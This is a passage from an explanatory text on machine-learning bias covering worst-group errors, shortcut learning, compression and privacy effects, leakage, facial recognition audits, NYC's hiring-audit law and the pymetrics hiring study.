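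Even checking each group's error rate can miss this problem. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained image models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The models were wrong about 2.4% of men and 7.2% of women, so they appeared to work better for men. But they missed 63% of blond men, compared with 19% of blond women. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, so a model that labels almost all men "not blond" is rarely wrong about men. To see this, the developer has to check false negatives and false positives separately within each group.

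### One model for groups that differ

A gap in earnings, which may mean either seasonal work or a lost job, shows how aggregation bias distorts a model's predictions. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers of each of four kinds:

| Borrower | True repayment rate | Prediction from the gap alone | Prediction from the gap plus type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, no gap | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Salaried, gap | 50% | 70% | 60% |
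| Seasonal, no gap | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Seasonal, gap | 90% | 70% | 80% |

A model given only the gap predicts 70% for everyone who has one, which is too low for seasonal workers and too high for salaried ones. The last column shows the predictions of the best simple additive model under squared loss when it is also given the type of work. This model still subtracts the same 20 points from everyone with a gap, so its predictions are off by 10 points for all four kinds of borrower. Adding more borrowers in the same proportions would not change either column.

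The developer needs a model in which the effect of a gap depends on the type of work. Training a separate model for each group achieves this but leaves each model with less data. Suresh and Guttag suggest training the groups' models together, so that they share what the groups have in common. They also point out that methods designed to predict without regard to group membership probably won't help, because the feature's meaning depends on the group.

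A real example comes from work by Patton and colleagues on Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Community members who interpreted the posts found local meanings in emojis and hashtags that general language software would miss. Some phrases that sounded aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper. The example shows convincingly that meanings differ, but it does not measure how many more mistakes a general model makes.

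### Shortcuts that hold only in the training data

A model can also rely on something that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, as document classifiers did with the tobacco litigation codes. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds to study this. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

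With ordinary training, a standard image model reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. On a test with the same mix, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues created the link between birds and backgrounds, so Waterbirds shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does. Their other two tasks used links that already existed in the data. In CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour and sex was the shortcut, accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% for the worst group. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, words such as "never" and "nothing" often accompany a contradiction. A language model trained to judge whether two sentences contradict each other had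 an accuracy of 82.5% on average and 65.7% for the worst group.

Unlike Model A, which sacrifices accuracy on the small groups during training, these models classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's *training* cases correctly. A large neural network can memorise 56 exceptions and still use the background for everything else, but memorising them does not help it classify new birds. Training error therefore does not reveal the shortcut. A developer who suspects one has to collect test cases where it fails, such as ducks on grass, and report the results on them separately.

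### Compression and privacy

Developers often shrink a trained model so that it runs on a phone or costs less to run. Pruning removes some of the model's internal numbers, quantization stores the numbers less precisely, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. When Hooker and colleagues pruned 95% of the numbers in their hair-colour models, average accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the pruned models wrongly labelled men as blond 49.5% more often than the unpruned models did, compared with 6.3% more often for women.

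Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression sacrifices rare features to preserve overall performance. Their figures show that compression increased errors unevenly, but the rarer group did not have the largest increase on every measure. The 49.5% rise in men's false positive rate was from a very low base, 0.9%, to about 1.4%. False negatives rose more for women, with a relative increase of 40% compared with 8% for men, and total errors rose by almost the same proportion for both sexes. The difference by age is clearer, as errors rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones.

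In later studies, the effect of compression on bias varies with the method. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites work in which moderate pruning need not increase bias but heavy pruning creates disparities. It also cites two comparisons in which pruning was riskier than quantization for language models. In speech recognition, *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that pruning half of a model more than doubled the gap between Black and Asian speakers in time lost to caption errors. Distillation mostly narrowed the gaps between accents.

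Distillation can widen some gaps in error rates between groups while narrowing others. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), a distilled model for predicting income had a smaller gap between the sexes than the original (0.080 against 0.093) but a larger one between racial groups (0.490 against 0.431). Some of those racial groups may have had only a few dozen test cases, so the second change could be partly due to chance. Since nobody can reliably predict whether a gap will widen or narrow, a developer should repeat the group tests on the distilled model that people will use.

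Privacy methods can have a similar cost. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model, so that the model reveals little about that person. The common training method does this in two steps:

1. For each case in a batch, the algorithm calculates the adjustment that would reduce the model's loss on that case. If the adjustment is larger than a set limit, the algorithm shrinks it to the limit. This is called clipping.
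2. The algorithm adds random noise to the sum of the clipped adjustments and then updates the model.

Unfamiliar cases need large adjustments, so clipping affects them most. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on handwritten digits after cutting the number of training 8s from 5,851 to 500. When they trained without clipping or noise, the average adjustment early in training had a size of about 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. A limit of 1 would reduce an adjustment of 12 to a twelfth of its size and an adjustment of 3 to a third. A batch of 256 digits also contained only two or three 8s, so the noise could easily outweigh their adjustments.

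Accuracy on the 8s fell from 97% with ordinary training to 77% with private training, while accuracy on the 2s fell only from 99% to 98%. With clipping but no noise, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so clipping alone explains only a small part of the drop. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyzes a simple kind of network mathematically and traces the disparities to clipping, the groups' shares of the data, and differences in the strength of their distinguishing features.

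However, a small group does not always lose the most accuracy. In another of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, on photographs of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles although there were relatively few of them. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) also found that the minority did not always lose more accuracy on two datasets about people, Adult and Dutch. A group's loss depends on how hard its cases are to learn as well as how many there are.

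### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers usually train many candidates and keep the one with the best score. Several may score almost equally well but still treat the same people differently. In a yes-or-no decision, whenever two models disagree, one of them is wrong. Two models with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ can therefore disagree about at most a share $e_1 + e_2$ of cases. If each model is wrong for 5% of a bank's applicants, up to 100 in every 1,000 could get a different decision depending on which model the bank keeps.

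When Hooker and colleagues pruned their models by removing half of the numbers in them, for example, average accuracy barely changed (94.81% against 94.73%). But the most common answer from 30 pruned models differed from that of 30 unpruned ones on 638 images, so a single unlucky training run cannot explain the changes. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a similar result for language models, in which quantization switched 5–13.6% of answers between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

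Models with tied scores can also fail differently in use. Sagawa and colleagues trained two versions of the Waterbirds model with average accuracies of 97.3% and 97.4%. Their accuracies on the worst group were 60.0% and 76.9%, respectively. Someone choosing by average accuracy would have had almost no reason to prefer either model, and would have discovered the difference only when examples from that group became common.

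When candidate models tie, the developer can choose the one that works better for the worst-served group, with little or no loss of accuracy. The investigators of Upstart's lending model searched for alternatives in this way. Hooker and colleagues propose a way to use disagreement between models for auditing, in which experts examine the cases on which compressed and uncompressed models disagree. These cases tend to include more of the rare features. The method requires no record of anyone's sex or race, though it will miss any case that both models get wrong in the same way.

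### Changing what training minimises

A developer who knows which group is at risk can give that group's mistakes more weight in training. In the example of Models A and B, counting each minority mistake as 1.3 mistakes would make training select Model B, because Model A's total would be $47.5 + 1.3 \times 20 = 73.5$ and Model B's would be $66.5 + 1.3 \times 5 = 73$. The hard part is choosing the weight, which means deciding how many extra mistakes about the majority are acceptable for each mistake avoided about the minority.

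Another option is to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} L\big(y_i,\, f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $g$ is a group and $n_g$ is the number of training cases in it. The formula calculates the average loss for each group and selects the model whose highest group average is smallest. Model A's highest group average is 40% and Model B's is 10%, so training now selects Model B, however small the minority is.

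When Sagawa and colleagues first trained a network on CelebA to minimise the worst group's loss, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%, the same as with the standard objective. The network had memorised the training data, so every group's training loss was close to zero and the new objective had little left to reduce. It improved worst-group accuracy once they also stopped the network from memorising, for example by ending training early.

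| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group objective, stopped early: average | Worst-group objective, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The worst group's accuracy rises by 12 to 47 points, and average accuracy falls by one to four. Sagawa and colleagues report a 1–3% drop in the average, but they compare with ordinary training that also stopped early. Stopping early without changing the objective would have been a mistake, since it cut the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7%.

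This method requires a group label for every training case, which many organisations do not have. It also protects only the groups someone thought to define. Another method, JTT, does not need group labels in training. It trains a model once, then trains again with extra weight on the cases the first model got wrong. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that on CelebA, JTT raised the worst group's accuracy from 44.9% to 79.7% but lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 87.8%. Private training limits the options further, because its privacy guarantee no longer holds if the developer simply repeats or overweights some cases.

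A fairness penalty adds a measure of unfairness to the loss, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ (lambda) that sets its weight. If the measure is the gap between the groups' error rates, Model A scores $6.75 + 35\lambda$ and Model B scores $7.15 + 3\lambda$, so Model B has the lower (better) score for any $\lambda$ above 0.0125. But a penalty on gaps can also favour a worse model. With $\lambda = 1$, a model that is wrong about 40% of *both* groups scores 40, lower than Model A's 41.75, although it helps nobody and harms the majority. Developers who use such a penalty should check that the gap closed because the worse-served group improved.

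*Where to Intervene* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared eight fairness methods on four datasets, training models on artificial records generated with differential privacy. Reweighting the cases reliably reduced differences in selection rates but lowered accuracy somewhat. Methods that built fairness into training left accuracy nearly unchanged but reduced disparities less. Adjusting the finished model's outputs often gave the best balance between accuracy and fairness. The methods may rank differently on ordinary records, because the artificial ones had lost some detail about the groups.

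None of these methods can repair a wrong label, because they all measure loss against the label. The health software that ranked patients by cost predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so a worst-group objective would have corrected little. Extra weight can even make wrong labels more damaging, because a correct prediction then counts as an error, and a method like JTT will train the model harder to reproduce the wrong label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three landbird species in Waterbirds are labeled "waterbird", which lowers the worst-group scores that researchers use to compare methods.

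### Whether bias is a data problem

In June 2020 an image-sharpening program turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the program made everyone look white because its training pictures mostly showed white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) says this view is popular among AI researchers and argues against it.

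There is a good deal to support the view that bias comes from the data rather than the algorithm. A general-purpose training algorithm contains nothing about race or sex, and with different data it would favour a different group. More examples often help, as they did for the women whose heart attacks a model had missed. Even the harms that researchers attribute to modelling tend to fall on people who are scarce in the data, such as blond men in CelebA. And no change to the algorithm could have fixed the hiring model whose labels recorded assessors' opinions of women.

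Stinson replies with a case in which the data had no errors to correct. School boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, and then could not hire teachers quickly enough for the last classes. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks. The example shows that a neutral rule can discriminate when an organisation uses it to ration something. But nobody trained a model, so the example is weak evidence against a claim about machine learning.

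Experiments that keep the data fixed and change only the training are better evidence that bias does not come only from the data. With the same 500 examples of the digit 8, accuracy on that digit was 97% with ordinary training and 77% with private training. With the same bird photographs, accuracy on the group the model did worst on was 60% or 86%, depending on the training objective and when training stopped.

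Hooker (2021) adds, in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, that a better modelling choice may cost less than repairing the data. Repair is expensive and requires a developer to know in advance which attributes matter and to have complete records of them. Some modelling choices do cost less, such as not pruning a model heavily, but minimising the worst group's loss requires the same group records that Hooker says are hard to get.

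LeCun was probably right about why the program produced white faces in particular. But his statement is false as a general rule, and it gives developers who believe it no reason to check whether a different objective or a less compressed model would have done better. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the statement can also shift blame onto annotators, who control little of the process. Stinson adds that finding where a bias arose does not settle who is responsible for it.

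### When software builds the pipeline

Language models now write much of the code that trains other models, including the lines that choose the features. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write training code for seven tasks, such as judging creditworthiness and predicting reoffending. Each task came with a list of available attributes, some sensitive (such as race, sex and age) and some useless (such as favourite colour). The code used a given sensitive attribute about 88% of the time, compared with about 59% when the researchers asked for simple if-then rules instead.

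The language models could tell which attributes were useless. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of the irrelevant ones. A general instruction to avoid bias had little effect on the training code, while listing the exact attributes to avoid worked well for the larger models:

| Language model | Sensitive attributes used by default | After an instruction naming them |
|---|---|---|
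| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 9% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 99% | 76% |

These figures measure a risk rather than actual harm, because Bui and colleagues did not train the models that the code described, so nobody knows whether their predictions would have been biased. The researchers also asked for only useful attributes, and race can be useful in the narrow sense that it helps to predict a label. Deleting race often fails to remove bias, and keeping it can help to correct prejudiced labels. But all 180 pipelines that the researchers checked by hand treated the sensitive attributes as ordinary inputs and used no fairness method. The language models came mostly from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently. A developer can easily check whether generated code uses sensitive attributes by reading its list of features.

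Other software automates the search for a good pipeline. Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, used a program that tries many combinations of training cases, features and model types, keeps the best, and varies them to produce new candidates. One version of the program scored candidates only on predictive performance. The other gave 80% of the weight to performance and 20% to three measures of fairness. Each version ran 150 times on each of three datasets.

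On average, the fairness measures improved by 14.5% and predictive performance fell by 9.4%. The fairness-aware search also used 35.7% less data and more often chose simple models, which are easier to inspect. The averages conceal large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates | Gap in ranking performance | Share of positive cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
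| Adult (income) | 4% smaller | 1% smaller | 8% larger | 64% → 61% |
| Credit card | 30% smaller | 26% smaller | 4% smaller | 37% → 26% |
| Bank marketing | 29% smaller | 13% smaller | 5% larger | 48% → 39% |

On Adult, the search gained very little. The gap in error rates remained at 0.97 on a scale where 1 is the worst, probably because Simões and Correia compared every combination of age, race and sex, and some combinations contain very few people. On the credit card data the gaps shrank much more, but the models found only 26% of the positive cases instead of 37%. A model that selects fewer people from every group will usually have smaller gaps between groups, which may explain some of the improvement. Before accepting such a result, a developer should compare each group's error rates before and after the change, not just the gap between them.

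## Why harms go unnoticed until someone examines the system

The makers of the systems described so far had usually tested them, often with good results. The tests of the health software and the St George's program relied on the same kind of records that contained the fault, so they could not have revealed it. In other cases a suitable test exists, but nobody runs it because the people with the necessary data and access don't want to know the result, and those who want to run it lack data or access.

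### Test labels with the same flaw as the training labels

Suppose a company's held-out test records cover 200 past applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 100 in each group were qualified. Reviewers marked 90 of the qualified people in group A as suitable but only 60 of those in group B, and rejected everyone who was unqualified. A model trained on other decisions by the same reviewers reproduces their judgments perfectly.

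| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the reviewers' labels | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy against the truth | 95% | 80% |
| Qualified people whom the model rejects | 10% | 40% |

Breaking the results down by group does not help, because every error rate measured against the labels is zero in both groups. The only visible sign is that the model recommends 45% of group A and 30% of group B. A company that trusts its reviewers will attribute this gap to a difference in qualifications.

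Someone has to judge a sample of the cases again to expose the flaw. The reviewers rejected 110 people in group A, of whom 10 were qualified, and 140 in group B, of whom 40 were. If new assessors looked at 50 rejected applications from each group, without knowing the group or the first decision, they would find about 5 qualified people in group A and 14 in group B. This works only if the new assessors do not share the original reviewers' prejudice, so a practical test of the work is better than a second opinion.

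Northcutt and colleagues showed how easily flawed test labels can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. They compared an 18-layer and a 50-layer image network on ImageNet. The 50-layer network is more accurate on the original labels, but the 18-layer network would be more accurate on corrected labels if the prevalence of mislabelled pictures rose by 6%.

### Averages that hide a group

*Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, is the best-known example of a good average hiding a bad result for one group. Buolamwini and Gebru audited three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They tested the programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so the test set had many darker and many lighter faces. The last column of the table comes from *Actionable Auditing* (2019), in which Raji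 and Buolamwini repeated the test after the companies had seen the results.

| Company | Overall accuracy | Errors, lighter-skinned men | Errors, darker-skinned women | Errors, darker-skinned women, repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

An older test set would have hidden even more. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, while 16.0% were darker-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. With that mix, IBM's error rates for the four groups would average

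$$0.044 \times 34.7 + 0.160 \times 12.0 + 0.202 \times 7.1 + 0.594 \times 0.3 \approx 5.1\%$$

The same program would therefore have scored about 95% instead of 88%, with no change in how it treated anyone.

All three companies had improved by the repeat test. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, were wrong about 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. The difference suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements, although five companies are too few to be sure.

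Critics of the audit often pointed out that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. Later tests showed disparities in recognition too. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms and reported that, in one-to-one matching, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that NIST's tests still show differences between groups.

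The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to compare a suspect's picture with custody photographs in the Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, gives the false positive identification rates as 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. This rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a wrong match. If 80% of such searches were for white people and 10% each for Black and Asian people, the overall rate would be about 1%, which sounds harmless. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the Home Office admitted to the disparity on "certain settings", so it also depends on how the police configure the software.

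An officer who checks a wrong facial recognition match can prevent a wrongful arrest. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match. It also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

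### Leaked test data and models never tested where people use them

A model can also score too well on a test because of leakage, which means it had access during development to information it will not have in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They counted only known cases, so the figure does not show what share of all papers have leakage.

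Some leaks come from a feature that reveals the answer. A model that predicts high blood pressure will look excellent if its features include drugs for high blood pressure. Other leaks come from preparing the training and test data together, for example by filling in missing values with averages from both.

Kapoor and Narayanan also rechecked research on predicting civil wars. Four papers had reported that complex machine learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All four had leakage, and after correction the complex models were not substantially better.

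Leakage is easy to cause by accident. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, four from each of 250 patients, and the developer puts a random 20% of the scans in the test set. For any test scan, the chance that the patient's other three scans are all in the test set is about $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. More than 99% of the test scans therefore show a patient who also appears in the training set. If the model's accuracy is 95% for those patients and 70% for new ones, its test accuracy will be almost 95%, but its accuracy on the hospital's next patients will be 70%. The developer can avoid this by dividing the data by patient instead of by scan. Anyone judging a model should also ask for the date on which each feature would be available.

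Even a well-run test on a developer's own data may not predict how a model will perform elsewhere. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of models that read chest scans and concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or underlying biases. Most of these models were research projects, but hospitals can also adopt a commercial model widely before any outsider tests it.

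Epic, a large US supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that warns staff about patients likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis and missed the other 67%. It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis, so only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

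Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning hospitals do before using the model. Moving the threshold would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The health news site STAT reported that in 2022 Epic overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports a further problem with the model that is closely related to leakage. The model's AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 for only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and those orders enter the records that the model uses. Some of the model's apparent skill may therefore have come from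 detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

Before relying on such a model, a hospital can run it for a few months without showing anyone the alerts, then count how many came early enough to be useful.

### Groups that nobody recorded

A company cannot compare its treatment of two groups if it never recorded who belonged to them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly audits of certain hiring software, broken down by race and sex. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 of these audits. The race or sex of some applicants was missing in 83% of them, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

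The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 breaks the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use to decide which hiring practices deserve a closer look. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing data could move this ratio. If $a$ people from a group applied, the software selected $s$ of them, and $x$ applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

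$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

Suppose the software selects 200 of 400 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black, the Black selection rate could range from 45/200 to 145/200, and the ratio from 0.45 to 1.45. A more realistic assumption is that the 100 have the same racial mix as the other applicants, so that 20 of them are Black. The ratio could still be as low as 0.75.

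In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the realistic one. Both figures allow for the software having rejected every unidentified member of the group, so they show how little the audits rule out, not how often the rule was broken. An employer normally knows how many of the unidentified applicants its software selected and could narrow the range by publishing that number.

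Rejected applicants have little evidence of bias because each sees only one result. If software recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, half of the men are rejected too, so a woman can infer almost nothing about bias from her own rejection. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with an ordinary statistical test, someone would need results for about 385 men and 385 women.

Researchers can make such comparisons by sending fictitious job applications. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 of them to 108 companies. This method suits written applications but is much harder to use on software that scores how people play a game or speak on video.

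There are serious privacy reasons not to record race, religion or disability. The records can leak, and an employer that holds them can use them to discriminate. People also have grounds to doubt an organisation's promises about how it will use the records. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau supplied population data that helped the government intern Japanese Americans. US rules generally bar lenders from asking credit card applicants about their race, partly because of the fear of discrimination, but require them to ask mortgage applicants.

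However, an organisation without a record of race can still discriminate, as St George's did, and the discrimination is harder to catch. *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) suggests that a trusted third party could hold the sensitive data and make the comparisons, so that the employer never sees any individual's race. The organisation also does not need everyone's data, because a few hundred volunteers from each group could reveal a large gap if they resemble the people who decline to answer.

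These safeguards answer the objection about employers better than the one about governments, since a government could order the third party to hand over its files. The case for collecting the data is therefore strongest where the decisions matter a great deal and the third party can delete the individual records soon after the comparison.

### Secrecy, contracts and reasons not to look

The British police software shows how a known fault can stay out of public view. According to its *Summary*, the Home Office commissioned the testing in winter 2023, two years before it published the results. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents indicating that the bias had been known for more than a year. Police forces had successfully argued against a measure that addressed it, complaining that the more accurate version produced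 fewer potential suspects. A longer list of suspects helps the police, while a wrong match mainly harms the person matched.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only in the week before the results came out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Police forces depended on the Home Office for the test. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), the Home Office commissioned the test as the provider of the system, so that forces could check whether they were meeting their legal duty on equality.

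Private companies have similar reasons to avoid examining their systems. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's audit law, puts the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published audit could supply evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more. An employer that cares only about its legal costs may therefore prefer to skip the audit.

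Lawyers can also help a company learn about a problem without disclosing it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers consider having outside counsel review their bias audits under legal privilege, to find gaps "before they become enforcement liabilities". The employer may well fix a fault found this way, but rejected applicants may never learn that it existed. The hiring software vendor Workday also treats its bias tests as privileged.

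Contracts can also make a system harder to examine. Most employers lease their hiring software, and *Null Compliance* notes that employers and the auditors they hire typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data and internal systems. An employer has the most influence before it signs, when it can insist on the right to test the software on its own applicants and share the results with an outside auditor. Staff who find a fault also need someone other than their own manager to report it to, because at St George's a manager silenced the administrator who objected.

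### A hiring tool that passed in total and failed job by job

Researchers rarely get access to a system's data on terms that protect their independence. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained data from the hiring software vendor pymetrics on 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people. The applications went to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

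The software works as follows:

1. Applicants play 12 or 16 short computer games, which measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks.
2. For each client, pymetrics takes the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role and trains a model to distinguish them from random people in its database.
3. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and recommends those above 0.5. Employers typically reject the rest without further review.

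The label is whether someone already works for the employer. If prejudice affected who got those jobs, test data from more of its employees would have the same flaw.

Taken together, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, comfortably above 0.8, and earlier research by pymetrics had also found no cause for concern in the totals. But US guidelines assess each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, they found these results among positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race:

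| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% (39,986) | 14.7% (115,317) |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Adverse impact here means that the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of positions tested. Without that correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises to 17.6%.

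In an interview with Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana explains that a model might favour one group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. For example, if equal numbers of Black and white applicants apply for each type of job, and the model recommends 60% of Black and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs and the reverse for finance jobs, it recommends 50% of each group overall.

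In the study's figures, the harm to Black applicants seems to have been diluted more than cancelled out by harm to white applicants, since only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on white applicants. In the positions that disadvantaged Black applicants, they would have received about 29 more recommendations per 100 applications if they had been selected at the same rate as the most selected group. Spread over all the Black applications in the comparison, the shortfall is only about 7 per 100, which is too small to bring the total ratio below 0.8. Grouping the positions by occupation also hid the problem, except in architecture and engineering.

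pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before clients use it, and the study does not establish why the gaps appeared anyway. Perhaps the people who applied for a job differed from those on whom pymetrics had checked the model.

Adverse impact is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race, so the study probably undercounts the affected positions. It covers one vendor, whose method is unusual, and software that reads résumés may behave differently.

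They also tested whether one vendor's models reject the same people repeatedly. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. If each decision were independent, about 3% ($0.418^4$) of people who applied to four positions would get no recommendation. The actual figure was 10%, and among people who applied to ten positions it was 4%. By contrast, in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, where employers used a mixture of methods, repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict.

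The study has no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some of this repetition may be justified. But when Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them. In a simulation in which people applied to related jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

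No single employer or applicant could have seen this pattern. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU does with very large online platforms.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the audit, and candidates have received notice. The law does not require the software to pass, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and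 still comply.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices under New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing reports do not prove that anyone broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same model and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the others are breaking the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

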